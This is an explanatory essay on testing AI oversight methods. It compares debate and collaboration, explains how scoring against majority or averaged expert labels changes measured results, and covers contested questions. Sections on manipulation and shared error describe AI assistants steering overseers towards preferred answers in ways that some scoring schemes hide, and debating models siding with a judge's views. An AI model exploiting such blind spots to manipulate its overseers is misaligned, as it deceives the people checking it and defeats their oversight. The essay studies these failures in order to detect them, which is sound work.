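Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the AI judge contributed very little to this result. The models agreed on an answer at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted it in 605 of 607 cases. On more than a third of the questions, both models and the judge accepted the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". Always believing the stronger model in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than collaboration did. The method thus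 passed the models' knowledge on to the judge but did little to check it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and say that debate and collaboration are similarly vulnerable to dishonest ones.

They also acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee a well-defined correct answer when the disagreements arise naturally. This is a bigger problem for collaboration than for debate, where the overseer at least hears a case for each side. If experts were divided on a question, two collaborating models would probably still settle on one answer, and the overseer would probably accept it.

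### Judgements on which experts differ

In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that real oversight includes many questions without agreed answers. They consider a plan to have AI agents do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. They distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a picture, are easy to supervise, but the dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

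Researchers might train a small model to behave deceptively and then test a method for catching it. Someone has to judge how much the result reveals about whether a much more capable model is deceptive. Most oversight methods break a hard task into easier parts and ask a person to judge each one. Bowkis and colleagues object that these methods assume one person can judge every part clearly and correctly, although experts will still disagree about some parts. They accept that the methods can help if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

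An overseer can judge each piece of evidence correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each provide some evidence that a new model is safe, but all ten rest on the same untested assumption. An overseer who treats them as independent will be far too confident. An experiment that scores each judgement separately would not detect this error.

Results on settled questions may therefore not carry over. In the debate experiments, one side always defended a false statement, and the method relies on falsehoods being hard to defend. When experts disagree, both sides may have a respectable case, so winning a debate is weaker evidence of being right. Overseers may also be able to check less. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems, where they could verify every answer. For three of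 five pairs of models, adding a critic made a weaker AI judge's verdicts more accurate. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues describe transfer to fuzzier subjects as a hypothesis, "not a finding from our experiments".

A question can have a correct answer even when experts disagree about it. Whether a new model will deceive its developers is a matter of fact, even if nobody can yet establish it. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. In an oversight experiment at that time, overseers who doubted that the aether existed would have been marked wrong.

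One proposal is to test oversight methods on tasks that experts find easy and other people find hard, as in sandwiching, or on completed research that the AI system has not seen. The second option suits contested questions because overseers can judge evidence from a time when experts still disagreed, and researchers can score their verdicts against the later result. But it covers only disagreements that later evidence resolved, which may be the easier ones.

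### How the reference changes the score

Suppose an experiment has 100 questions with two possible answers each. Experts all agree on 70 of them and split 60–40 on the other 30. An overseer gets 63 of the settled questions right with AI assistance and 55 without it, and guesses on the contested ones in both cases.

When answers are scored against the majority label, a guess on a contested question is right half the time, which adds 15 points to each overseer's score. The assisted overseer therefore scores 78 and the unassisted one 70. A typical expert gets all 70 settled questions right and agrees with the majority on 60% of the contested ones, for a total of 88.

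The researchers could instead score answers against a randomly drawn expert. A guess still matches that expert half the time, so the overseers' scores stay the same. Two randomly drawn experts agree on a contested question 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, which adds 15.6 points and gives the expert a score of 85.6.

Researchers often want to know how much of the gap between non-experts and experts the assistance closed:

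| Reference | Unassisted | Assisted | Ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 70 | 78 | 88 | 44% |
| Randomly drawn expert | 70 | 78 | 85.6 | 51% |
| Majority label, with a perfect score as the ceiling | 70 | 78 | 100 | 27% |
| Settled questions only | 55 | 63 | 70 | 53% |

The assistance added eight correct answers in every row, but the share of the gap closed ranges from 27% to 53% because the ceiling changes. The 27% is misleading because it compares the overseer with a score that a typical expert would not reach. In a published exam experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the assistant closed 55% of the gap between participants working alone and the experts' estimated score, but 42% of the gap to a perfect score.

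Contested questions also add noise. If the researchers score against the majority label, lucky guesses can raise or lower the measured difference between the two overseers by about 7.6 points, so a real gain of 8 points could appear as almost zero or almost 16. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend scoring against each available rater and averaging the scores. With many experts, a guess on a contested question then earns 0.6 or 0.4 of a point instead of 1 or 0, and the margin of error from guessing shrinks to about 1.5 points.

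Resnick and colleagues recommend this method when several judgements can be valid, and also when there is one correct answer but mistakes on obvious items do more harm than mistakes on borderline ones. For example, a hospital may face greater liability for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have.

### Three alternatives to the majority label

Researchers could score only the settled questions, which gives the cleanest measure of whether assistance helps people find correct answers. As in tests of AI judges, one group of experts should choose the settled questions and another should provide the expert score. The main drawback is that the researchers learn nothing about the other 30 questions, where an assistant may have the most influence because overseers have the least to check its answers against.

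Researchers could also compare the answers of a group of overseers with the distribution of expert answers. If assisted overseers split 50–50 on a question where experts split 60–40, the distance between the soft labels is 0.2. This comparison requires several overseers per question. It is useful if the developer wants overseers to reflect the range of expert opinion, but a group can match the proportions without understanding the question. Another method is to ask each overseer to estimate what share of experts would choose each answer. That estimate has a correct value even when the original question doesn't, so researchers can score a single overseer. But it tests knowledge of expert opinion rather than the ability to make a sound decision.

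The remaining alternative is to score overseers against their own better-informed judgement. Irving and Askell describe the ideal, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, as the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and an awareness of their own biases. They expect people to disagree about what is good or bad even then. An experiment can only approximate this ideal. After an overseer gives a verdict with AI assistance, researchers could provide the full evidence, the best arguments from experts on both sides and several more hours, then ask again. If the overseer stands by 27 of 30 verdicts, the assistance probably led to conclusions the overseer would have reached with more effort.

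This method doesn't penalize anyone for siding with a minority of experts, but it is expensive. People may stubbornly defend their first answer, so some participants should do the long review without having seen the assistant's arguments. Irving and Askell also doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose answers may depend on the order in which they see the arguments.

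### Manipulation and shared error

The main objection to perspectivist scoring is that it can excuse manipulation. Some expert will defend either answer to a contested question, so an assistant can push overseers towards whichever answer it prefers without their appearing to be wrong. In the example, suppose the assistant controls the overseer's verdict on all 30 contested questions:

| What happens on the contested questions | Score against the majority label | Average score against all experts | Score if any answer an expert gave counts as right |
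|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer guesses | 78 | 78 | 93 |
| The assistant pushes the majority's answer | 93 | 81 | 93 |
| The assistant pushes the minority's answer | 63 | 75 | 93 |

Accepting any expert's answer hides the manipulation completely, and averaging over experts lowers the score by only three points when an assistant pushes the minority's answer. Merging the experts' labels into a majority label lowers it by 15, so the objection has merit. But the majority label also rewards an assistant for pushing the majority's answer. The overseer then scores 93, above the typical expert's 88, without knowing any more about the subject.

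There is evidence that AI systems adapt to overseers on such questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, held debates between language models on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first recorded which side each model consistently favoured. When they then described a judge with opposing views and let the models choose a side, the models tended to choose the judge's. Because the questions had no correct answers, the researchers measured how often each debater won. When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage, so the outcome depended partly on speaking order, which has no bearing on who is right.

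Better arguments were not reliably more persuasive either. Models won more often when they defended the side they had originally favoured, but another AI judge rated their arguments for the opposite side as better. These results come from models available in 2025 and from AI judges, so the results don't show how easily current models could manipulate people.

Shared error is a broader problem because it can affect any score based on human labels. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which the labels are wrong on 10% of items. Someone who is always right will match 90% of the labels. So will someone who repeats all of the raters' mistakes and makes an equal number of new ones, despite being right only 80% of the time. Neither storing the raters' labels separately nor taking a majority vote reveals the mistakes they share.

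Resnick and colleagues conclude that no way of scoring against human labels has a theoretical justification when the question has an objective answer but nobody has it, and a mistake does the same harm whether the item is obvious or borderline. They consider such cases uncommon, but deciding whether a new model is safe to release seems to be one, since approving a deceptive model could be just as harmful whether or not most experts would have caught the deception. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to become more of a problem as developers train AI systems on human approval, because the remaining mistakes will be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

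A panel of overseers offers limited protection if its members are too similar. In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, groups of seven AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the group combined different models with different personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Agreement among similar overseers may reflect pressure to conform more than the strength of the arguments.

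### When a forced label punishes sound judgement

Defenders of perspectivist scoring can reply that a forced label penalizes people for reasonable judgements. An expert who answers all 70 settled questions correctly and sides with the minority on all 30 contested ones scores 70 against the majority label, the same as the non-expert without assistance. A developer who selected overseers by this score would reject a competent person, and training an AI system on the score would teach the system to predict the majority.

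*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes further problems with forcing AI judges to give one label in cases that have no determinate answer. The label can hide a value judgement by making it seem to follow directly from the written criteria. Forcing a label also removes a chance to express uncertainty or reconsider the categories. The same applies to people in oversight experiments. When the evidence doesn't settle a question, an overseer who says so is right, but a form with two options doesn't allow that answer.

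This reply works only if more than one answer is defensible, and disagreement among experts does not establish that. Before the experiment, researchers should have the experts review each other's reasons, as the annotators in *VariErr NLI* did. If the experts still disagree about a matter of fact, researchers should treat the correct answer as unknown instead of treating both answers as right.

They can also test for manipulation on contested questions without knowing the correct answer. For each question, they randomly assign the assistant to argue for A with some overseers and for B with others. If 80% of overseers choose A in the first group and 30% in the second, the assistant's assigned side changed the share choosing A by 50 percentage points. Some change is reasonable, because good arguments should persuade people. Settled questions help interpret the figure because they show how often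 the same overseers follow an assistant that is wrong. If they do so half the time, as Rahman and colleagues' participants did, their verdicts on contested questions deserve little trust.

Irving and Askell suggest that when a question depends on disagreements between people, an AI system should choose an action that is reasonable on either view or leave the matter for further human deliberation. Experiments could give overseers a similar option by letting them mark a question as contested. Researchers would then count how many of the 30 contested questions an overseer marks, and how many of the 70 settled ones are marked by mistake. An assistant that talks overseers into false certainty would lower the first count, whichever side it favoured. The second count would rise if an overseer marked every hard question as contested to avoid deciding it.
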